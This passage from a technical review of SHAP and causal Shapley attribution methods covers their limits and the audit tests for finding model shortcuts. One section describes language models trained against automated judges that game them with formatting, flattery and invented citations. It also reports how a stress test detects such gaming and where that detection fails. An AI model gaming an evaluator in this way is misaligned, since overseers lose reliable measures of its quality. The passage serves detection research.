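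They also reversed the order to look for unfair discrimination in simulated college admissions. In one dataset, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. When department was always known before gender, gender got no credit in the first dataset and some in the second. The test separated the two datasets, but a legitimate unrecorded difference, such as better preparation in one group, could also give gender some credit.

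Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the equal weights and change the value function instead:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the known features to their values. Unknown features then change if the known ones affect them in the world, and otherwise keep their usual distribution. The interventional rule leaves out these changes, while the conditional rule updates what is expected of the unknown features based on every known one, even when the unknown feature affects the known one.

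Heskes and colleagues demonstrated causal Shapley values on an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. Interventional SHAP attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited season, because season affects temperature, and so distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one. Asymmetric Shapley values gave season most of the credit.

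To calculate causal Shapley values, an analyst has to supply a partial causal order of the features. If she can't order some correlated features, she must also specify whether they influence one another or share a hidden cause. These choices can change the result more than anything in the model. The 100 exam answers fit all three of the following assumptions about length and correctness equally well.

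| Assumption, for a long correct answer | Causal: length | Causal: correctness | Asymmetric: length | Asymmetric: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden cause affects both | 0.3275 | 0.1275 | 0.2475 | 0.2075 |
| Correctness affects length | 0.1875 | 0.2675 | 0.07 | 0.385 |
| Length affects correctness | 0.3875 | 0.0675 | 0.425 | 0.03 |

If a hidden cause such as understanding explains why correct answers tend to be long, setting either feature does not change the other, and the causal credits equal the interventional ones. If correctness affects length, perhaps because a correct answer takes more steps to write out, then making an answer correct gives it a 90 per cent chance of being long. The expected score rises to 0.93, and correctness gets credit for some of the score that length produces.

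The second row should worry an auditor because correctness now ranks first, even though the causal story is plausible and the scorer has not changed. The method of Heskes and colleagues helps in part by separating a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. Of the 0.2675 credited to correctness, 0.1275 is direct and 0.14 passes through length. But length's credit stays at 0.1875, well below its interventional credit, so an auditor who wants to know how heavily the scorer relies on length should still use the interventional value.

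Asymmetric values can also change when the analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is on. When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first feature comes before the second, with an effect of zero strength, the asymmetric credits change to 0 and 0.5, while the causal credits stay the same. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the method's benefits, and they ask for an expert to verify them.

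Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, assign credit to the arrows of the graph and then add up the credit on the arrows that leave each feature. Their method, DAG-SHAP, can fix the value that travels along one arrow without changing the feature's other arrows. In the exam example, if correctness affects length, DAG-SHAP gives correctness 0.39 and length only 0.07, so it hides the scorer's reliance on length even more than causal Shapley values do.

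Sun and colleagues argue for their method, DAG-SHAP, with a small example. The first feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is the first plus another random number from the same range, and the outcome is the larger of the two features. When the features equal 1 and 2, causal Shapley values give 0.75 to the first and 1.25 to the second, while DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. These values are calculated from a baseline of 0, but the average outcome is 1, and the paper uses the average as its baseline elsewhere. With a baseline of 1, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 0.5.

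*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data. It uses the PC algorithm, which infers possible arrows by testing which variables become independent once others are known. It then adjusts each feature's credit for the strength of that feature's causal paths to the target. Independence tests can rule out some graphs when there are many variables, but they can't distinguish between the three assumptions in the table when the only variables are length and correctness.

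### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Causal Shapley values still explain the model's output. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts a target by averaging two features, one a cause of the target and the other an effect of it. For one case, conditional SHAP credits the effect with about 0.19 and causal SHAP credits it with 0.125. The effect gets credit because the model uses it, even though it has no influence on the target, which is its cause.

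A method called do-SHAP explains the outcome itself. Its value function is the expected outcome, Y, when someone sets the known features:

$$v_{\text{do}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) proves that any feature that does not affect the outcome, directly or through other variables, has a do-Shapley value of exactly zero. The effect in the averaging model and reported bugs in the subscription example would therefore both get zero.

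Computing do-SHAP used to require a separate formula, and often separate models, for every set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and simulate each intervention in it. This makes do-SHAP practical for larger graphs, but the analyst still has to know the full causal graph, and the data must be sufficient in principle to determine every effect used in the calculation.

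Suppose an auditor wants to explain why a long answer is likely to be correct. A model that predicts correctness from length alone predicts 0.9 for long answers, and ordinary SHAP attributes 0.4 to length. If she draws a causal graph with no arrow from length to correctness, do-SHAP attributes zero to length, but only because she left the arrow out. If she includes the arrow and treats understanding as an unmeasured common cause, she cannot determine the effect of length from the 100 answers, so she cannot compute its do-SHAP value.

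## Whether attributions can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

An auditor of the exam scorer would probably suspect length before looking at any plots, because graders are known to favour long answers. With most models, she has less reason to suspect a particular feature. She may want to confirm a specific suspicion, discover a shortcut nobody has thought of, or certify that the model uses none.

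An attribution method can be good at confirming suspected shortcuts and still be poor at finding unsuspected ones, because confirmation is the easier task. If length receives non-zero interventional credit, computed from combinations of values that can occur, then the scorer relies on length, and the auditor already knows why she objects to that. To discover a shortcut, she has to notice the feature and recognise that something is wrong with it. To certify the model, she would have to rule out every feature, every combination of features and every change in the conditions of use.

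### Networks trained to rely on a tag, stripes or blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attributions can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. They trained neural networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays for arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training data, they marked the pictures of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classed a network as spurious if adding the mark to pictures it had placed in other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them into the marked class, and as normal if none of the marks moved more than 10 per cent.

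They then applied four methods that colour each pixel by its influence on the output to both kinds of network, and measured how similar the maps looked. On their scale, 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were as follows.

| Maps compared | A high value means | Three gradient methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
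| Spurious network on tagged pictures, and the tag alone | The map reveals a known tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged pictures | The map gives no warning of an unknown tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal networks on tagged pictures | False alarms are likely | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, and the tag alone | False alarms are likely | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

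The maps usually highlighted the tag when someone knew to show the network a tagged picture. They also highlighted it, though often less strongly, for networks that did not rely on it. Guided Backprop revealed the tag most reliably but also produced the most false alarms. All four methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but values of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak similarity on the scale the researchers use, so the two networks' maps did differ. The difference might come from the tag or from training two networks separately, which can also change attributions. Comparing two normal networks would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

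They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other.

| Median rating of a spurious network | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a gradient map | 3 | 3 |
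| TCAV, which scores the influence of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the spurious network without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. The explanations still made people more doubtful. Groups that saw any of them gave the spurious network a median rating at least a point lower than groups that saw only predictions, and without a warning the SmoothGrad and TCAV groups gave a normal network a 4.

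### What carries over to named columns

This experiment tested gradient methods on image networks, not SHAP on tree models, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to other kinds of data. Some of the difficulties are specific to images. A viewer has to group pixels into an object before judging whether the object matters, whereas each column of a table already has a name and its own bar in a SHAP plot. The false alarms may not carry over either, because exact interventional SHAP gives zero to a column that never changes the output, although conditional and path-dependent values can raise the same kind of false alarm.

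The problem of the untagged picture does carry over. Suppose the auditor has only the 50 short answers and uses them both as the cases to explain and as the background. Length never varies, so it gets zero credit on every answer. Correctness gets 0.18 on the correct answers and −0.02 on the wrong ones, and its bar makes up the whole total. The plots would look like those of a scorer that relies only on correctness, although this one passes any answer that is long enough. Averaging can also hide a shortcut that is rare in the sample.

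Tabular data also has a counterpart to blur, because a shortcut may be spread across several columns. In the Brazilian port data, the port, the berth and the mooring date were together almost enough to identify the answer. SHAP would divide the credit among these three columns, and nobody would question them because each is a reasonable input for a model of ship turnaround.

The auditor also has to recognise the shortcut. Air temperature and the Kitsune timestamp looked out of place at the top of a ranking, but an earlier diagnosis of angina would not have, so attributions help with discovery mainly when a feature's name suggests that it is a shortcut. The known successes are also weak evidence of how often such audits succeed, since a shortcut that every auditor missed would not appear in a paper.

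### A classifier that reads explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. When they tested the measures on artificial maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 for revealing a known signal, but a map of pure noise scored 0.965.

Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each kind of mark, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 networks in each group to teach a classifier to tell the two groups apart, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where chance is 50 per cent.

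On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier using pixel maps was right 80 per cent of the time when the mark was a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise spread over the whole picture. It did better with explanations that list influential training pictures, at 80 to 89 per cent. When pictures belonged to the marked class but did not carry the mark, its accuracy from pixel maps was 84 to 90 per cent. An explanation can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut even when the picture lacks the mark, though Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see that evidence.

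This shows that the information exists, but an auditor would have trouble using it. The classifier learned from explanations already labeled with the right answer, and the researchers had to choose a mark before they could train networks that relied on it. Someone auditing a single deployed model has no collection of labeled explanations. She could train her own tree models with planted shortcuts, but she could plant only shortcuts she had thought of.

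### Why one attribution can be no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) contains a theorem that applies even when the auditor has a particular feature in mind. The theorem concerns a limited change to one feature in a single case. For example, an auditor might ask whether adding or deleting a few words would change the score of a particular answer. She sees only the attribution for that answer and has to choose between two possibilities, such as the score staying flat or rising.

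The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear, in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, if it treats each feature separately when the model adds up a separate function of each one. Interventional SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense, since it can credit correctness in a model that outputs only length, but this gives an auditor little advantage.

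Together, the two properties fix the credit in any additive model. If f<sub>j</sub> is the part of the model that depends on feature j, then

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\left[f_j(X_j)\right]$$

The credit depends on the function's value at the case and its average over the background. The function's behavior close to the case affects the credit only through that average.

Suppose the length-only model received a word count instead of a yes/no value, and the case has 300 words. If half of the background answers have 300 words and half have 100, the credit is half the difference between the model's outputs at 300 and 100 words.

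| Model's output | Credit for word count | After deleting 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 below 200 words, 1 above | 0.5 | Stays at 1 |
| 0 below 295 words, 1 above | 0.5 | Falls to 0 |
| 1 everywhere | 0 | Stays at 1 |
| 0 from 150 to 295 words, otherwise 1 | 0 | Falls to 0 |

A credit of 0.5 or 0 does not by itself show whether changing the feature would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the set of possible models is rich enough, it includes a model for every combination of local behaviour and credit, because one can adjust the function far from the case until the average gives that credit.

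The comparison with guessing follows in three steps.

1. Take one model whose output responds to the feature and one whose output does not, with the same credit.
2. Any rule based on the credit must treat them alike. If it answers "responds" with probability h, it is right about the responsive model with probability h and about the other with probability 1 − h.
3. The rule's guaranteed accuracies on the two kinds of model, its sensitivity and specificity, therefore cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin achieves exactly that.

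This is a worst-case result over all the models in the set. For a much simpler family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, which is a high error rate but still better than random guessing.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also affects ordinary models. They trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and used the size of each feature's SHAP value to judge whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true sensitivity, they changed the feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and ran the network. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, and results were similar for changes of 1 to 50 per cent of the range. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better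 on the tabular data. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to testing whether SHAP can detect shortcuts in named columns, but it did not include tree models.

### What the theorem leaves open for a known tree

The proof assumes continuous inputs and a set of models that includes continuous piecewise linear functions. Tree ensembles compute step functions, so the theorem does not formally cover a set that contains only trees. But small trees can compute all four functions in the table, so those examples apply to trees too.

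An auditor's position is still much better than the theorem might suggest. The theorem restricts her to one case, but she can compute credits for many. In an additive model with a fixed background, the average cancels when she compares two cases:

$$\phi_j(x_j)-\phi_j(x'_j)=f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j)$$

A dependence plot that includes answers of 290 and 300 words would therefore show the drop at 295. When features interact, as they do in the exam scorer, the match is only approximate.

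The theorem limits only what she can infer from an attribution alone, and she can also run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and prove that enough runs will settle the question for models whose slope is limited. In their example with ten features, detecting more than 90 per cent of sensitive models without false alarms takes about 20,000 runs. Checking a single column is easier with a tree, because the tree's output can change only at the thresholds it uses. One run in each interval between neighbouring thresholds shows every effect that column can have on the output for a given case.

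### What a zero shows

A SHAP value near zero does not prove that a feature has no effect, though readers often take it as proof. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used near-zero Shapley values to identify eligibility criteria with no effect on patients' survival. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes an earlier paper's version of the guarantee behind SHAP, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This guarantee does not imply that a feature with a contribution of 0 has no influence.

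Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define influence strictly. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. Otherwise it is irrelevant. If the exam scorer outputs only pass or fail, a long answer always passes, so length is relevant to its verdict and correctness is not.

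*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero. This can happen in a model with only four features, each 0 or 1. The output equals the first feature if the other three are all alike, and is the opposite of the first feature otherwise. Changing the first feature therefore always changes the output. In this example, all 16 combinations of features are equally common, and the case being explained has every feature equal to 1, so its output is 1.

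| Other features already known | Expected output before the first feature is known | Expected output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each row accounts for a quarter of the orders, so the changes average to zero. The feature gets no credit in this case, even though it can reverse the output in every case. Conditional SHAP gives the same result because the features are independent. Other cases would reveal that the model uses the feature, since its credit is a third, positive or negative, whenever the last three features are not all alike. Even an exact zero on one case is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the feature.

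SHAP can also make the opposite error and give credit to an irrelevant feature. In a four-feature decision tree that Marques-Silva and Huang use, the values of three features guarantee the prediction for one case, so the fourth is irrelevant to it. The fourth can still receive credit because it changes the output for some other combinations of feature values. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

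One reply is that SHAP was not designed to identify which features guarantee a prediction. It averages over combinations of values, so a feature can affect the average without being needed for the prediction being explained. This fairly answers the objection about irrelevant features, and an auditor may even want to know that a feature matters in other cases. It does not justify the value of zero in the four-feature example, because the output there does change with the feature.

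Later papers in this line of criticism keep the Shapley formula and attribute the flaws to the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes properties that a value function should have and simple changes to the SHAP software that achieve some of them. The proposed functions are at least as hard to compute as the usual ones. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise says the flaws result solely from the choice of value function, and adopts a replacement modelled on those used in game theory. A replacement of this kind would suit an auditor who wants to know which features guarantee a verdict, but not one who wants to know how much a feature affects a score.

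### When a feature can safely be dropped

A SHAP value of zero on every case in the data doesn't rule out that the model's output depends on the feature, as the ring-shaped example of Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows. They prove that the cases checked have to include every combination of values that the individual columns allow. A feature's interventional SHAP value is zero on all of these combinations if and only if the output does not depend on that feature for any of them.

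Real values are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem puts a number on what their remedy of shuffling the columns guarantees for small ones. The shuffled rows must serve both as the cases to explain and as the background. Let the output lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the number of features. If the feature's mean absolute SHAP is then at most ε, there is a function g that does not use the feature and satisfies

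$$\text{mean squared difference between } f \text{ and } g \;<\; d^2\varepsilon$$

For the bound to guarantee a typical difference of at most 0.05, ε must be 0.000025 or less in a model with ten features and below 0.000003 in a model with 30. A bar that merely looks short on a chart is far above these limits. The true difference may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

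The average also covers shuffled rows, not real ones. If columns are strongly correlated, real cases may make up only a small part of the shuffled data, and the error on them could be larger than the average. Another theorem extends the result to KernelSHAP, adding a term for sampling error. It does not require KernelSHAP's estimates to be close to the true SHAP values.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for choosing which features to drop, and that they aimed to give a common practice a sound basis. For a tree ensemble, the auditor can start by checking whether any split uses the column. If none does, the model cannot rely on that column directly, though it may still use a proxy for it.

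Safe removal can rule out columns one at a time, but it cannot show that a whole model is free of shortcuts. A useful model has to rely on some columns, so there will always be some that can't be ruled out, and the auditor still won't know whether any of them is a shortcut.

### Eight kinds of SHAP value in a fraud-detection study

Even an informative attribution has to help the person who reads it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from card payments and four public datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans and income. The models were logistic regression and LightGBM.

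Participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short written reasons based on them. They marked each case as a risk or not, and said how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. The study randomly varied which of eight definitions of SHAP was used, but kept the display the same. The definitions included the interventional and conditional versions, versions with fixed reference points, and one with background cases chosen by their output.

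None of the eight had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The estimates ranged from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of a correct decision to a 19 per cent rise, but they are imprecise. For conditional SHAP, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 30 per cent to a rise of about 40 per cent, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Explanations didn't generally speed up decisions either.

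The odds of reporting higher confidence did rise, by 58 per cent with conditional SHAP, 55 per cent with counterfactual SHAP, which compares a case with altered versions that get a different prediction, and 49 per cent with a baseline of average values. The paper reports that explanations consistently increased confidence, but the odds rose by only 11 per cent with the interventional version and 2 per cent with one that fills in values uniformly, and neither increase is distinguishable from zero.

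Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. More confidence without more accuracy is a reason to worry about this, but direct evidence would require showing that explanations made people more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. The reported results don't separate the cases where the model was wrong from those where it was right.

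Standard measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people found useful. The version with background cases chosen by output concentrated its credit on the fewest features and did best on a test that restores features in order of importance and records how quickly the model's certainty returns. However, participants were significantly less likely to call it clear. The version they most often called clear draws a value for each unknown feature separately, and it was unremarkable on most of the measures. Across cases, none of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and confidence was lower when explanations concentrated on fewer features.

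To produce explanations quickly, the study used neural networks to predict SHAP values. For interventional SHAP, the predicted top feature matched the one from a slower reference calculation 80 per cent of the time. The figure was 63 per cent for conditional SHAP and 53 per cent for counterfactual SHAP, the two versions that raised confidence most. Some of their effect on confidence may therefore come from errors in the displayed values rather than from their definitions.

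The participants judged individual cases and did not look for shortcuts, so the study does not measure how well people discover them. The chart also showed only four of the 54 features in the payment data, so a shortcut that always ranked fifth would never have appeared on it.

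## Tests that confirm or refute a suspected shortcut

A SHAP plot can help an auditor identify a suspected shortcut feature, but she needs other evidence to show what the model does with it and whether that matters. Six tests supply most of this evidence. Each answers a different question, and some examine a model other than the deployed one.

| Test | Model examined | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the feature | Deployed | Does the output respond to this feature? |
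| Conflict cases | Deployed | Which feature wins when the two disagree? |
| Permute the feature | Deployed | How much accuracy depends on the feature's values? |
| Remove it and retrain | New | Can the other columns replace it? |
| Train on it alone | New | How well does it predict the label by itself? |
| Data with the link broken | Either | Does the performance survive? |

### Editing the feature

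The auditor copies each row, changes only the suspect column and runs the model on both versions. For the 100 exam answers, switching from short to long raises the score by 0.65 on average, while switching from wrong to correct raises it by only 0.25. Changing length reverses all 100 verdicts, and changing correctness reverses none.

Changing an input's length and checking whether the prediction changes gives the most direct evidence of reliance, because it needs no background data or value function. The test can still miss an effect if the auditor tries too few values, so she should try one from each interval between the tree's thresholds. If several columns record length, she should change them all together.

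Changing only the word-count column shows whether the model responds to that column, but it can produce rows that no text could, such as 300 words in 100 characters. A student who pads an answer may also change its average sentence length and number of spelling mistakes. To find out how padding affects the model's output, the auditor has to pad the text and recompute every column.

### Controlled edits in text: the Evaluator Stress Test

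*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses edits to catch language models that game an automated judge. A model trained to score well with such a judge may learn to add headers and bullet points instead of improving what it writes.

For each output, the Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions with different formatting but the same content, and five with the same formatting but different wording. The reformatted versions stay within 5 per cent of the original length, so that length can't explain the result. The judge scores them all. With Δ<sub>fmt</sub> for the average fall in score after the format edits, Δ<sub>cnt</sub> for the average fall after the content edits, and ε for a small constant, the test computes

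$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\varepsilon}$$

and flags the output as gaming if G is above 0.6.

On 1,200 cases labelled by people, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2 per cent (the share of flagged cases that were gaming) and a recall of 78.6 per cent (the share of gaming cases that were flagged). But other tables in the paper give 71.7 and 75.2 per cent overall, and show the higher figures for one task, summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. The lower figures are probably the better estimate. These figures are for the edits combined with two other detectors, one checking whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings and the other checking whether the model's reasoning is valid. Without the edits, F1 falls from 0.734 to 0.694.

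Edits can expose gaming only if they change the features it depends on. Used alone, the test detected 76 per cent of the gaming that depended on format, but only 12 to 18 per cent of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, which reformatting does not remove.

The paper also reports a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent for agents trained by reinforcement learning in games and simulations, which its appendix attributes to six detectors that monitor rewards and behaviour. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for the same six categories of detector, so they provide little evidence about controlled edits.

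An auditor working with a table can switch one column and know that the others stayed the same, whereas reformatting a text can alter its meaning. Akter and colleagues therefore check their edits with automated measures of similarity, and report that false alarms rose from 6.2 to 18.3 per cent when format edits failed those checks. Their content edits also have to preserve meaning, so Δ<sub>cnt</sub> measures the judge's sensitivity to wording more than to quality. In the exam data, by contrast, switching an answer from wrong to correct changes exactly what the score is meant to reward.

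The ratio G also works badly when the content edit improves the answer. For a long correct answer, shortening it lowers the score by 0.7 and making it wrong lowers the score by 0.3, so G is 0.7 and the test would flag it. For a long wrong answer, shortening it lowers the score by 0.6 but correcting it raises the score by 0.3, so G is 2, which is outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. An auditor working with tabular data does better to report the two effects separately. She also can't apply the paper's precision and recall to her audit, because they come from many outputs that people had labelled as gaming or not, and she has one model and one suspect column.

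### Conflict cases

The auditor can also measure the model's accuracy on just the conflict cases, the real rows where the shortcut and the intended feature disagree. The exam scorer gets all ten wrong, passing the five long wrong answers with a score of 0.7 and failing the five short correct ones with a score of 0.3.

These rows occurred, so the test doesn't rely on impossible inputs. But conflict cases may be hard for some other reason. Long wrong answers, for example, might contain subtle errors that would also fool a careful grader. The auditor can rule this out for the exam scorer by changing only the length of the same ten answers. The scorer fails the five long wrong answers when she shortens them and passes the five short correct ones when she lengthens them, so length explains all ten errors.

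A strong shortcut leaves few conflict cases to test. If the ten were a random sample from a larger collection, and other inputs could also affect the score, ten errors out of ten would give 95 per cent confidence only that the model misjudges at least 74 per cent of such cases. With three errors out of three, the figure would be 37 per cent. Finding conflict cases can also take a lot of work, because most datasets have no column for the intended quality. Someone has to judge the answers by hand, and at the rate in the exam data, they would read about ten answers for each conflict case they found.

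### Permuting the feature

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced with random forests, measures how much worse a fixed model predicts when one column is shuffled. Let L be the loss, N the number of rows, and x<sub>i</sub><sup>π,j</sup> row i after a random shuffle of column j. The importance of feature j is

$$\text{VI}_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

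Shuffling length in the exam data turns about half the answers into conflict cases, so the scorer's accuracy falls from 90 per cent to about 50. Shuffling the correctness column, while keeping the true labels, leaves accuracy at 90 per cent because no verdict depends on that column. The contrast is less extreme with squared error, which rises on average from 0.0535 to 0.2475 when length is shuffled and to 0.1125 when correctness is shuffled.

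Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that shuffling one of several correlated columns makes the model predict on combinations of values absent from its training data. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column marks men as pregnant as often as women. They showed the effect on importance rankings in a simulation with ten features and known coefficients, where five features had the same effect on the outcome. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked both above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger effect. For linear models, the ranking remained correct.

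For random forests, they traced the error to how trees predict in regions with no training data. Suppose the outcome depends only on feature A, and feature B is highly correlated with it. No training case has a high A and a low B, so a leaf that covers such a point takes its value from cases some distance away, where both features are high or both are low. Whether the prediction is high or low then depends partly on B. Shuffling B moves many cases into these regions, which makes B appear important.

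This objection is strongest when permutation is used to learn about the world, because Hooker and Mentch judge the rankings by the formula that generated the data. As with interventional SHAP, an auditor of a fixed forest needs to know whether the new combinations can occur in use, and the same applies to edits. All four combinations occur in the exam data.

The proposed alternatives to unrestricted permutation all require extra modelling. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) argues that variable importance requires at least one more model. One alternative shuffles or redraws a feature according to its distribution given the other features, which avoids most impossible combinations of values.

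That remedy can hide a shortcut completely. In the exam data, it means shuffling length only among answers with the same correctness. Afterwards, 45 of the 50 correct answers are still long and 45 of the 50 wrong ones are still short, so the scorer's total error does not change. Length gets an importance of zero although it decides every verdict, because the groups are defined by the label itself, and length adds no information about the label within a group. Individual scores do change, by 0.117 on average, compared with 0.325 under an ordinary shuffle. An auditor who permutes within groups should therefore record changes in the output as well as in the error.

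### Removing the feature and retraining

Retraining without the suspect column keeps the new model's inputs within the range of real data. But the results apply to that new model, which may behave quite differently from the deployed one.

Suppose graders gave the 100 answers marks equal to the four scores, and the scorer learned to reproduce those marks. A tree with both columns explains all the variation in the marks. Without correctness it explains 97 per cent, and without length 79 per cent. Removing length has the larger effect, but 79 per cent may still look reassuring for a model that has lost the feature behind every verdict. The tree now uses correctness to explain much of the variation that it previously explained with length. If the table also held a line count that marked the same 50 answers as long, dropping the word count would not reduce the variation explained.

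The choice of label also matters. If the new tree is trained on true correctness instead of marks, and without length, it gets 100 answers right, compared with the old scorer's 90. That improvement would help the school, but it would not show how the old scorer reached its verdicts.

Hooker and Mentch found this substitution in all the alternatives they tried, including one that shuffles the column before retraining to keep the number of columns the same. Correlated features lost importance because the model could use one in place of the other. In hourly bicycle-rental data, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but quite low when they retrained the forest after the shuffle, perhaps because other columns carried much of the same information. They advise removing correlated features in pairs and then retraining.

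An auditor can follow this advice for a shortcut and its proxies, such as word count and line count, but not for a shortcut and the intended feature. Removing both length and correctness would leave the exam scorer with nothing to score on, and the loss of accuracy would not show which of the two mattered.

### Training on the suspect alone

Training a model on only the suspect column shows how well a model could do using that shortcut alone. Length alone predicts correctness for 90 of the 100 exam answers, so any scorer trained on them could do well without assessing whether the answers are correct.

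Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found a more extreme case in a widely used collection of real and fake news. The 21,417 real articles all came from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers regularly score above 0.98 on this collection. Verma trained one on the subject field alone, and it reached an F1 of 1.000 because real articles carried one of two subject labels and fake articles one of six others.

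A text-only classifier does not use the subject field, so the result does not show how such a classifier works. Verma then removed the agency's name, which appeared in 99.2 per cent of the real articles, and the duplicates, which had put copies of 19 per cent of the test articles in the training data. F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. (The paper's abstract counts the subject field as a third removal, but the model that scored 0.9935 already excluded it.) Even deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words left an F1 of 0.926.

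The remaining signal was house style. The strongest evidence for a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, and the strongest evidence for a fake one included "video" and image credits. An auditor who removed only the agency's name might have concluded that the classifier didn't depend on the source, even though it could still use many other traces of the source. No publisher in the collection had both real and fake articles, so there were no conflict cases to separate style from truth.

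A high score on this test does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a legitimate feature can score just as well. In the exam data, the correctness column alone predicts correctness perfectly. A shortcut can also score low if it reveals the label only in combination with another column.

It also does not show that a particular model uses the feature. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how easily an audit can confuse the two. They trained an image network to recognise skin cancer from pictures without a microscope-lens artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then audited it on sets of pictures in which the artefact was increasingly associated with melanoma. A linear probe, which checks whether a concept can be read from the network's internal values, gave the artefact more and more importance, up to 12 per cent of the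 total. Their own method, which accounts for correlations with the outcome and with other concepts, kept it below 1 per cent in the last two layers. The same check would work for tabular data. The auditor trains a control model without the suspected feature or its proxies and confirms that the test does not report reliance on that feature.

### Data from another place or time

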